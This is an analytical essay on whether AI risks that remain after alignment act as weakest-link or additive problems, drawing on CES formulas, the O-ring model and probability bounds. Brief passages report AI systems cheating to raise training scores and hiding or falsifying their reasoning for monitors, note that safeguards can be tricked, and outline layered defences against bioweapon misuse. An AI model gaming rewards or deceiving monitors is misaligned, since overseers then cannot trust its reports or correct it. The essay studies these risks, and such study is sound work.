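# Are the AI risks that remain after alignment weakest-link problems or additive ones?

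## What the question is and which risks it covers

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people give them. Most arguments about catastrophic risk from AI concern what happens if that research fails and powerful systems work against the people who built them. A smaller literature covers post-alignment risks, which remain even if AI systems do what their operators intend. People could use AI to kill on a large scale, a small group could use it to take over a country, whole populations could gradually lose their influence, and a society that stayed in control could pursue the wrong goals.

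Anyone with money, staff or political capital to devote to these risks needs a view on how they combine. A good future may require avoiding every one of them, so that a single failure undoes the successes elsewhere. Or the results may add up, so that doing well on one risk makes up for doing badly on another.

### What alignment settles and what it leaves open

Alignment here means intent alignment. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the usual definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if A is trying to do what H wants it to do. The definition concerns motives rather than competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its operator prefers them to oranges is still aligned. Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow because he saw getting an AI to try to do the right thing as a separate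 problem from working out which thing is right. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, his example of misalignment was a system that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

That definition doesn't restrict who H is or what H wants, which leaves four post-alignment risks. H may be malicious. H may belong to a very small group. There may be millions of operators, each served faithfully, with a joint result that none of them chose. Or H may simply want the wrong thing.

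Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological or cyber weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, supposes that AI systems do what humans want and that anyone can rent one. He argues that so far, the people able to release a plague have mostly been highly trained specialists with a lot to lose, while the people who want to release one have lacked the skill. A rented AI could guide a disturbed loner through the work step by step over weeks or months. Amodei thinks millions of people or more could die. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that without substantial defensive preparation, one release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth. A developer can train its models to put the developer's intentions above the user's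 and refuse such requests, but Amodei concedes that people can trick every model into ignoring those intentions.

In power concentration, a small group uses AI to gain lasting control that others cannot check. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a dictator who replaces them with completely loyal drones and robots. Successful alignment is part of the danger here, because an aligned army would reliably do what the dictator intends. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum essay that also assumes alignment is solved, warns of states more stable and more totalitarian than any before.

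In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without a dictator or a coup. A firm might hand its purchasing to AI because its competitors have, then its hiring, then its strategy, while a ministry does the same with its casework and later its drafting of laws. Each handover is voluntary and sensible on its own. Eventually the state no longer needs its citizens as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, and has little reason left to listen to them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this to competitive incentives and coordination failures, which operate even if every individual system behaves as its user intends.

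Some people doubt that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. If that is right, counting both gradual disempowerment and power concentration in full counts some futures twice. It still seems worth distinguishing the two because they need different safeguards. Laws against coups, for example, do not prevent a transfer of influence that nobody plotted. But a probability for one should not include the other without saying so.

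Moral error is the loss of most of the value a society could have had because it acts on mistaken or careless values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of digital minds. Companies may build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can feel, and they would profit from training those systems to deny that they can, or to say they prefer to serve. If some of them do feel, the result could resemble the farming of broiler chickens, which breeders have selected to grow as fast as possible and which have no say in it. A second example, from *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, is population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how many people there should be and how well off they should be. A society that gets this wrong could lose almost all the value it could have had. Moral error is the hardest of the four risks to notice from inside, because a society that makes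 it might still be peaceful, rich and content.

### The two answers

On the first answer, humanity has to avoid all four risks. If a world controls bioweapons, keeps power spread out and keeps humans in charge, but fills itself with suffering digital minds, its three successes count for little. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* applies this view to moral questions. It argues that on most of them, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view, and one mistake could be enough to lose much or most of the achievable value. *No easy eutopia* (2025) concludes from this that mostly great futures are rare, even among futures that do well on average across many factors.

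The second answer is that gains and losses offset each other. A world with somewhat more concentrated power and excellent protection against pandemics might be about as good as a freer one that suffers an occasional attack. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes a "hot mess" in which many factors together lead to a very bad outcome and nobody can point to a single cause. This fits the second answer better than the first. He guesses that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) turns out badly, it will be in this way. If harm builds up like that, reducing any one contribution helps whatever happens to the others. But harm that accumulates need not be additive, since a society might absorb many small losses and then collapse after one more.

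The two answers have different practical implications once one risk is going badly. A funder might conclude, for example, that a lasting concentration of power is now nearly certain. If the risks are weakest-link problems, extra spending on pandemic defence then achieves little, because the future has already lost most of its value. If they are additive, that spending achieves as much as before. The answer need not be the same for all four risks. An attack that kills everyone plainly cancels every other success, whereas a moderate rise in inequality does not.

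The risks that remain after alignment may have different causes, but governments still have to compare them when deciding what to fund. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, separates autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because they need not share causes or safeguards. They may interact, but that "does not justify collapsing them into one universal risk equation." This is a sound warning about causes, since a model of how terrorists acquire pathogens will not explain how a parliament loses its authority. But a government that puts ten million pounds into vaccine research and none into oversight of its automated police has still weighed one risk against the other, even if only implicitly.

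### "And" for success, "or" for failure

On the first answer, a good outcome requires avoiding all of catastrophic misuse, a lasting seizure of power, disempowerment and grave moral error (success is conjunctive), which is the same as saying that any one of them is enough for a bad outcome (failure is disjunctive). This causes a good deal of confusion, because somebody who says that many things have to go right is predicting trouble, while somebody who says that many things have to go wrong is predicting safety. A listener who catches only "many things have to happen" can come away with the opposite of what the speaker meant.

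Both kinds of list turn up in arguments about AI. Sceptics tend to take one disaster and list its steps. An attacker has to want mass death, get an AI to help despite its safeguards, obtain the materials, and succeed before anyone can respond. Each extra step makes that disaster less likely. Pessimists tend to list disasters, and each extra entry makes it less likely that humanity avoids them all. The sceptic and the pessimist can both be right, because the steps lie within one route to failure and the disasters are separate routes. (How far the length of either list should move anyone also depends on whether the items are independent, which they mostly are not.)

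On the second answer neither "and" nor "or" fits. The outcome comes in degrees and no single item decides it.

### Three levels at which things combine

The question applies at three levels. The top level is the four risks, which include the pessimist's disasters, and the question there is whether success on one risk makes up for failure on another. The middle level is the actors who have to guard against a given risk: AI companies, governments and laboratories. The bottom level is the layers of defence against that risk, which are the sceptic's steps. Whether the problem is weakest-link or additive can change from one level to the next, so the answer at one level is poor evidence about the others.

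Amodei describes several layers of defense against biological misuse. Developers train their models to refuse to help. A classifier, a separate program that checks the model's output, blocks text related to bioweapons. Companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for. If all of that fails, early detection, air disinfection and fast vaccines can limit the damage. An attacker has to get past the early layers one after another, so a single layer that holds can be enough to stop the attack, and a strong classifier can make up for weak screening.

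The pattern may reverse among actors. Amodei warns that when AI systems escape control, the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. He has a similar worry about misuse. Classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, no rule requires companies to keep them, and a competitor can save money by dropping them. An attacker will then go to whichever company has dropped them.

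The two levels are also nested. DNA screening is one layer, but many firms have to carry it out. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. An attacker needs only one willing provider, so the two that did not fulfil the order added almost no protection, and the screening layer is close to absent in practice.

How actors' efforts combine also depends on the risk. Amodei says he fears destruction from small actors and tyranny from large ones, because a person can destroy what is hard to defend, while someone seizing power has to overcome everyone else. One careless company may be enough to let a bioterrorist through. A would-be autocrat has to outmatch all his rivals together, so a few strong and vigilant rivals might stop him even if the rest are inattentive.

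The success of layered defence in fields like aviation or biosecurity therefore does not support the view that different AI risks are additive. Good vaccines can make up for poor screening, but it does not follow that they can make up for a dictatorship.

### Where the question came from

MacAskill and Moorhouse argued against a view they describe as common among people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On that view, only alignment needs work now, because humanity either fails at it and loses control for good, or succeeds and then uses aligned superintelligence to solve every other problem.

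Their reply begins by listing "grand challenges" under ten headings, from AI takeover to space governance, including one for challenges nobody has thought of yet. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into a decade, so that these challenges arrive faster than institutions can handle them. They then ask which challenges people can safely leave to a future superintelligence. They count nanotechnology among these, because it will probably come late and preparing for it now has limited value. For other challenges, they give several reasons why waiting fails.

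- A challenge may arrive before the help does. Someone could seize a country or an AI company with AI of only intermediate ability. Superintelligence would come too late to restore the balance, because the person who seized power would control it.
- Some opportunities close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and early rules on autonomous weapons or outer space may set precedents that last. Rivals can also agree to share power only while neither knows who will win. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to each than a 20% chance of all of them, but the eventual winner no longer has a reason to sign.
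- Preparation affects who gets to use superintelligent advice, how soon, and whether the advice is honest or flattering.

This argument establishes that alignment is not enough, but not that humanity must meet every challenge. A development counts as a grand challenge if decisions about handling it shift the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, on a scale from immediate human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and cooperates. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime hold 1% of all resources for ever could qualify, and that loss would be serious but far from total. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that a society that gets the most important challenges right will be able to correct its mistakes on others.

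A shorter essay that circulated on AI safety forums comes nearer to the first answer. It discusses three problems that survive alignment: competitors race to deploy unsafe systems, whoever gets advanced AI first dominates everyone else, and people lose their bargaining power once AI produces all the wealth. The essay introduces each problem by supposing that the previous one has gone well, as if they had to be solved one after another. One reader objected that an AI aligned with human values would look after people whether or not they had economic power. The author replied that he meant intent alignment. Under the reader's broader definition, several post-alignment risks disappear, but only because solving them becomes part of alignment.

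Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses appeared overnight, and names five dangers. The first, that the geniuses have hostile aims, is the alignment problem. The other four correspond roughly to post-alignment risks, as do several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's headings.

| Post-alignment risk | Nearest grand challenges | Nearest of the adviser's fears |
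|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Highly destructive technologies | Misuse for destruction |
| Power concentration | Power-concentrating mechanisms; value lock-in | Misuse for seizing power |
| Gradual disempowerment | New competitive pressures | Economic disruption; indirect effects |
| Moral error | Digital minds; space governance | None of its own |

Near the end of the essay, Amodei writes that the number of risks and "the need to deal with all of them at once" create a gauntlet that humanity must run. Someone running a gauntlet has to survive every blow, so the image suggests that the risks are weakest-link problems. He does not argue for this, though, and part of his essay suggests a different answer. He hopes that if AI is safe, serves no oppressive government and really works on people's behalf, people can use it to anticipate and prevent the slower, indirect harms. Humanity therefore seems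 to have to avoid a few of the dangers first, which would make the rest easier to deal with. He adds that measures against one danger can worsen another, which neither a simple weakest-link model nor a simple additive one captures.

### Whether the premise is premature

All of this assumes that alignment works, an assumption many people find strange. When MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper appeared on a discussion forum, one commenter objected that nobody had shown that aligning superintelligence is possible even in principle. If AI takeover is the default outcome, the other challenges never arise, because they all require humans to be in charge.

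Moorhouse replied by comparing one person who puts the chance of AI takeover at 60% with another who puts it at 1%. Other things equal, the first should think work against takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But work on post-alignment risks matters only if takeover does not happen, which the first thinks 40% likely and the second 99%. The first should therefore think this work about 0.4 times as important as the second does (40 divided by 99), a difference of only two and a half times. The commenter answered that he put the chance of takeover at about 90%, which lowers the ratio to 0.1, and that the only way to avoid takeover was not to build superintelligence, which would make the other work redundant anyway.

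The arithmetic is right as far as it goes, and it shows how pessimistic one has to be before post-alignment work stops mattering. The commenter's second point is stronger. He denies that there is any future in which humans build superintelligence and keep control of it. But this proves less than he wanted, because two of the four risks don't require superintelligence. The loner Amodei describes needs an AI that can teach him virology well, and the power grab MacAskill and Moorhouse describe needs AI of intermediate ability. If AI development halted, both risks would remain, with AI at whatever level it had reached.

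Some developers may solve alignment while others do not. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main abilities, and have not lost control. Carlsmith notes that a totalitarian regime could still put the technology to bad use after the problem is solved in this sense. One developer could also solve it too late to stop a rogue system that a more careless developer has released. The premise that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend is stronger, because it covers the careless developers too.

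The question assumes that alignment has been solved, which is not yet true in late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. She reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release their strongest internal models. Researchers have found no technical solution for controlling these models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. Her sources describe systems that cheat to earn higher scores in training and that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal does not make it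 safe.

People at both companies are discussing a proposal to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only in-house. Only a few firms could then use the most capable AI in the world, and the question of who can check those firms would arise long before anyone has solved alignment.

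## Choosing a formula for how the risks combine

Economists can write the weakest-link and additive cases as two settings of a single formula, with many other settings in between. The setting determines how much one bad score lowers the overall result, and how much more a funder gains by improving a weak area than a strong one.

Suppose we score a society on each risk from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success). It gets 0.9 on misuse, 0.9 on power concentration and 0.3 on moral error, so it is safe and free but, for example, treats its digital minds badly. These scores are illustrative, and the example omits gradual disempowerment to keep the arithmetic short.

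### One family of formulas

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use it to describe how several people's contributions to a public good combine, but it works for any set of scores. For three scores x₁, x₂ and x₃, the overall result M is

M = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + w₃x₃^ρ)^(1/ρ)

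The formula raises each score to the power ρ (the Greek letter rho), takes the weighted average, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ, which returns it to the original scale. The weights w express how much each risk matters; they add up to one, and here each is a third. The power ρ controls how far a high score can make up for a low one.

Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input replaces another. If the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio in which it uses them by σ%. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets ρ at 0.8, so σ is 5, to represent technology that easily replaces human skill. "Constant" means σ stays the same whatever the scores are.

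The table applies five members of the family to the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Its last two columns show the result when the weak score or one of the strong scores rises by 0.1.

| Formula | ρ | σ | Result | 0.3 becomes 0.4 | One 0.9 becomes 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (best-shot) | towards +∞ | towards 0 from below | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean (additive) | 1 | infinite | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
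| Geometric mean (multiplicative) | towards 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Minimum (weakest-link) | towards −∞ | towards 0 from above | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The same society rates as fairly good or very bad depending on the formula, and the formula also affects where a funder's work helps most. With the arithmetic mean, a funder can work on any of the three risks with equal effect. With the harmonic mean, the same improvement is worth more than eight times as much on moral error as on misuse. With the minimum, work on misuse achieves nothing until society does as well on moral error as it does on misuse. With the maximum, only the strongest area is worth improving, which makes little sense for these risks but can suit a search in which one success is enough.

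When σ is near zero, the formula approximates either the minimum or the maximum, depending on whether σ is positive or negative. Using ρ instead avoids this ambiguity.

The word "complements" can also mislead. Here it means that a gain on one risk makes gains on the others more valuable, which is true whenever ρ is below 1. Economists who write about automation often reserve the word for cases where σ is below 1, which means ρ is below 0. In those cases, even an unlimited amount of one input cannot make up for a shortage of another. When ρ is between 0 and 1, efforts reinforce each other, but a score of zero on one risk does not reduce the total to zero. With ρ at 0.5, for example, the society in the example would still get 0.40 if its score on moral error fell to zero, while the geometric mean (ρ = 0) would give it zero.

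### Kremer's O-ring model

In 1986, cold weather made the space shuttle Challenger's rubber O-rings brittle. They leaked, and the shuttle exploded. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, according to Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, who is quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

Kremer supposed that making a product takes several tasks, with one worker on each. Each worker has some chance q of doing the task properly, and a single failure makes the product worthless. If the failures are independent, expected output is the value of a perfect product multiplied by every worker's chance of success:

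expected output = V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The value of making one worker more reliable depends on how reliable the others are. Suppose a product is worth 1 if both of its tasks succeed and 0 otherwise. Replacing a worker who succeeds 50% of the time with one who succeeds 90% of the time adds 0.36 to expected output if the other worker succeeds 90% of the time, but only 0.20 if the other succeeds 50% of the time. The tasks are complements because improving one adds more when the other is more likely to succeed.

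Kremer concluded that good workers end up together, because a firm that already has one gains more from hiring another and can outbid a firm with a poor one. Two workers with skill 0.9 and two with skill 0.5 produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 if paired by skill, but only 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 in mixed pairs. The difference is always the square of the gap in skill, here 0.4 squared, so matching produces more whenever the workers differ. The model also helps explain how modest differences in skill could produce large differences in income between countries. With ten tasks, workers at 0.95 produce about 70% more than workers at 0.9.

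Only part of this carries over to AI. Matching doesn't, because it requires several firms among which to distribute the good workers, and humanity has one future. But success in one area does raise the stakes in the others. A funder who becomes more confident that the world will control bioweapons should care more about preventing a dictatorship, because there is more to lose. Moorhouse similarly replied that the better the chance of avoiding AI takeover, the more the work on problems other than alignment matters.

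Kremer's product differs from a strict minimum in two opposing ways. First, a product lets strength in one task partly compensate for weakness in another. With two tasks at 0.9 and 0.3, perfecting the stronger one raises the product from 0.27 to 0.30, while the minimum stays at 0.30. Second, a product falls with each imperfect task added, so ten tasks at 0.9 have a product of 0.35 but a minimum of 0.9. Adding another well-managed risk to the list therefore reduces overall safety slightly under a product, but not under a minimum.

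In 2011 Jones used weak links to help explain why some countries remain so much poorer than others. He argued that a problem at any point in a chain of production can reduce output substantially. He has since applied the idea to AI.

### Why unlimited software would add so little

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study how much of past growth came from automation and what AI might add. In their model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks through a CES function with σ below 1, so the tasks are complements. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper, so people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. AI risks can likewise be additive at one level and weakest-link at another.

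They then imagine AI making software unlimited. Software is about 2% of GDP. If it has a share s of the economy, an unlimited supply multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ = 1/2, the formula works like the average speed of a journey in which software is one leg, taking 2% of the time. Making that leg instantaneous would shorten the journey by 2%, so the average speed can rise by at most about 2%. With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the maximum gain from better software is just under 1%.

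They also consider unlimited cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth, which seems very little for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. The result depends heavily on σ, however. Output rises by half if σ is 1/2 and more than triples if σ is 3/4. Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from Jones's published essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The same formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2.

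The case for a low σ is fairly good. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labour nearly always find an elasticity below 1, and Jones and Tonetti cite a review whose preferred average is 0.3. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because these estimates also include the effect of firms moving tasks from workers to machines. They also note that chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share would have grown as computing became cheaper. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly but still needs somebody to decide which matrix to invert.

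Unlimited software would add little, but automating more and more tasks has added a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only used better machines for the old ones, American business would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Most of the gain therefore came from automating new tasks, which strengthened additional links in the chain.

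That estimate is less certain than the formula. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when firms automated them. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's figure, the gap they can establish between machines and people in American business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### How slowly growth could explode

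To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. This feedback can make growth explode, but the tasks that still need people slow it down.

The paper has two main scenarios. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation across American business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. The paper also compares a version where machines eventually take over every task with one where people keep 3% of tasks forever. The difference is eventually enormous, but the paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

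In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations break down at that point, so the date is best read as the start of extremely rapid growth. The explosion takes decades even in this scenario, which they regard as an extreme case.

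Two critics think AI will remove the bottlenecks sooner. In July 2026, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor responded to a later version of the fast scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, and expects at least 30% by then. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some work for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because robots will by then be able to learn general labour. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of systems whose learning carries over between tasks.

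The elasticity, σ, still matters once people are no longer the weak links, although the blogger argues otherwise. If energy becomes the scarce input, σ still determines how tightly energy limits output. But the weakest link could then improve faster. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, and a society with capable robots could surely build power stations faster than that.

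Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, examines the model's structure instead. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model also has no separate category for ideas that improve AI itself, and no stock of digital workers that could grow much faster than the human population. Coey makes no forecast and concedes that displacing a model requires offering a better one.

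Some recent theory supports the point about aiming at bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve by accumulating data, capital flows to the tasks with the least data if tasks cannot easily replace one another, and automation eventually reaches every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that AI research has bottlenecks too. If AI agents can do only part of the work, a shortage of human researchers or of computing power for experiments or training could slow the improvement of AI.

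The critics have a good case that the last tasks may be automated sooner than the historical record suggests. But the two sides mainly disagree about how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor accepts that some will limit growth after 2030, and Jones and Tonetti accept that growth can explode once the weak links are gone. Neither side's forecast settles how separate catastrophes combine.

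### Do weak links delay the benefits and hasten the harm?

Jones at first found the slow simulations reassuring. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, Balsinde (2026) reports that humanity may have time to deal with inequality, politics and AI's existential risks. Jones had changed his mind by June. In a podcast interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), he described a chain of twenty links. Making seventeen of them infinitely strong achieves little while the other three remain weak, but breaking any one makes the chain useless. He concluded that the good arrives slowly while "the bad can happen very quickly", and said he was probably more worried than a year before. In the abstract of his essay, Jones writes more cautiously that weak links "may actually speed up the risks".

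With weak links, the formula makes large losses reduce output far more than equally large gains raise it. With σ at 1/2 and software at 2% of the economy, unlimited software raises output by 2%. Losing half of all software reduces output by about 2%, losing 90% reduces it by 15%, and losing 99% reduces it by two thirds. With σ at 0.3, losing 90% reduces output by about half. In an additive economy, losing all software would reduce output by 2%. Small changes are roughly symmetric, since 1% more software helps about as much as 1% less hurts. The asymmetry therefore becomes important only when an attack knocks out most of an essential service for long enough that people cannot work around it.

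This explains why the harm could be large, but not why it should come soon. The timing depends on which abilities AI acquires first. If one ability is enough to do great damage, the damage can come as soon as AI has that ability, whereas large economic gains require machines to take over nearly all the essential tasks. Jones's example is software engineering. An AI that can write code as well as the best human can also break into an electricity grid or a bank, and Jones thought that Mythos, then Anthropic's latest model, had already reached that level. The argument is strongest for hacking because a hacker doesn't need robots or laboratories.

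It is weaker for engineered viruses, because an attacker also has to complete a chain of steps. Jones imagines a terrorist who asks an AI to design a virus deadlier than Ebola that causes no symptoms for a month. He concedes that the terrorist might need a laboratory and that most designs would fail, but replies that the AI could design a hundred. Those designs don't help a terrorist who cannot make any of them in a laboratory. By Jones's own reasoning, unlimited progress on one step still leaves the attacker dependent on the others, although he needs to succeed only once, unlike an honest producer.

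For power concentration, weak links may even delay the harm. If machines can do only seventeen of the twenty jobs that keep a dictator in power, the people in the other three can still desert or strike. Workers that production still needs also keep some bargaining power, which should slow gradual disempowerment. If Bayesian Investor is right about robots, both protections could disappear around 2030. Jones's claim therefore fits acts of destruction better than attempts to rule or a gradual loss of influence.

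A broken chain can also be repaired. Jones told his interviewer that when Foxconn had trouble making the iPhone 15, there were fewer phones and Apple earned considerably less. Apple survived the shortfall. He also observed that American incomes were back on their long-run path a decade after the Great Depression. The model describes how much an economy produces at a given time, so if a link breaks and then recovers, only the output in between is lost. A failure can ruin the whole future only if it prevents its own repair, perhaps by killing nearly everyone or by installing a regime that nobody can remove. The model includes neither possibility.

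### What the choice of scale does

Anyone who applies a CES function to the four risks has to choose both the weights and ρ by judgement. Jones and Tonetti can weight a task by its share of costs, because a factory's inputs have prices, and they can draw on decades of data to estimate how easily one input replaces another. But nobody buys or sells protection against moral error, and we have no data on a range of civilisations that failed in different ways.

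In an economy, prices also give companies a reason to find and fix the weakest link. Jones points out in slides for a May 2026 talk that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns. Coey expects companies to direct research there for this reason. But strengthening the weakest protection against catastrophe may not earn anyone money. For example, a company that profits from not asking whether its AI systems can suffer will not work to raise a score of 0.3 on moral error.

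Another limitation is that σ is constant. A society might reasonably accept a little more inequality for much better protection against pandemics, but no amount of protection would compensate it for a permanent tyranny. The trade is easy while both scores are fairly high and becomes impossible as one approaches zero. A single σ cannot describe both situations well, though nested CES functions can come closer.

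Whether adding is the right formula depends on the scale used to measure harm, even when the facts are not in dispute. In one world, one disaster kills a thousand people and another kills a million. In a second world, two disasters kill a hundred thousand people each. Adding up the deaths makes the first world about five times worse. But if we grade each disaster by the number of zeros in its death toll, roughly as earthquake scales do, the first world scores 3 + 6 = 9 and the second scores 5 + 5 = 10, so adding the grades wrongly makes the second world look worse.

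Within the CES family, a change of units can also change whether a problem is additive. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a multiplicative problem becomes additive when measured in logarithms. Similarly, the harmonic mean of speeds over equal distances becomes an ordinary average if we measure the travel times instead. Two analysts can therefore agree about everything that might happen and still disagree about whether the risks are additive, because they have chosen different units.

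One solution is to score each risk by its effect on the final outcome. The score is the share of the best achievable value that would remain if that risk went badly and all the others went perfectly. This definition rules out the arithmetic mean. If a society scores 1 on two risks and 0.6 on the third, its outcome is 0.6 by definition, but the mean is 0.87.

Three other formulas remain, and they differ only when two things go wrong together. Suppose two risks each have a score of 0.6, so that either alone would destroy 40% of the value. If both destroy the same 40%, the outcome is the minimum, 0.6, as in the weakest-link formula, and fixing one gains nothing. If each destroys 40% of whatever the other leaves, the outcome is the product, 0.36, and fixing one gains 0.24. If they destroy different parts, the losses add up, the outcome is 0.2, and fixing one gains 0.4. On this scale the additive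 formula gives the worst outcome and the weakest-link formula the best, the reverse of their order in the table of means. Choosing between the formulas requires knowing how much of the future each failure would destroy on its own, and how much of that another failure would have destroyed anyway.

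## Working out the chance of avoiding every risk

Suppose that any one of the four failures would destroy the whole value of the future. Whether each would is a separate question, but assuming it leaves only one unknown: how often more than one of them would occur in the same future. *Total existential risk*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about catastrophic risk, defends a similar assumption. It argues that the differences in value between ruined futures are small compared with how far they all fall short of what humanity could achieve. It allows exceptions, such as a future full of suffering rather than empty of value. A moral error about digital minds could be one of these exceptions.

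Each risk is now an event that either happens or does not, so we only need its probability. We can illustrate the arithmetic with made-up figures: 5% for catastrophic misuse, 20% for power concentration, 10% for gradual disempowerment and 40% for moral error.

### Why the answer can be anything from 25% to 60%

Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. Misuse ruins 5 of them, power concentration 20, gradual disempowerment 10 and moral error 40. The number of futures that avoid all four risks depends on how much these groups overlap.

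If no future suffers two failures, the number ruined is 5 + 20 + 10 + 40 = 75, and 25 escape. If the failures overlap as much as they can, moral error ruins 40 futures and the other three strike only within those 40, so 60 escape. No arrangement gives a number outside this range, because the failures together cannot ruin more futures than the four figures added up, or fewer than the largest of them. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of the four failures, then

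1 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) ≤ chance of avoiding all four ≤ 1 − (largest p)

If the four figures add up to more than 100%, the lower limit is zero.

Most people start by assuming the failures are independent, meaning that learning one has happened doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance of avoiding all four is then the product of the separate chances, 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 41%, which lies between the limits.

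If no two of the failures can happen together, the problem is exactly additive, since each percentage point taken off any risk adds a point to the chance of avoiding them all. If the failures overlap completely, the problem is weakest-link, because the overall chance equals the lowest of the four chances of success. If they are independent, the overall chance is the four chances multiplied together. Once the four figures are settled, the right formula therefore depends on which failures tend to happen together.

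### What one percentage point is worth

The table shows how many points the chance of avoiding all four risks gains when one risk falls by a single percentage point.

| How the failures overlap | Chance of avoiding all four | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Moral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 41% | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
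| Completely | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearly all of these numbers follow from the rule that preventing a failure saves a future only if no other failure would have ruined it. If the failures don't overlap, every future rescued from misuse is saved. If they are independent, a future rescued from misuse still has to avoid the other three failures, and its chance of doing so is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 43%. If they overlap completely, moral error still ruins every future rescued from misuse.

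The 1 in the bottom right corner assumes that the work corrects moral error only in futures with no other failure. In half of the 40 futures that moral error ruins, someone has also seized power, and correcting the moral error would not undo that. Work that helped evenly across all 40 would therefore be worth only half a point.

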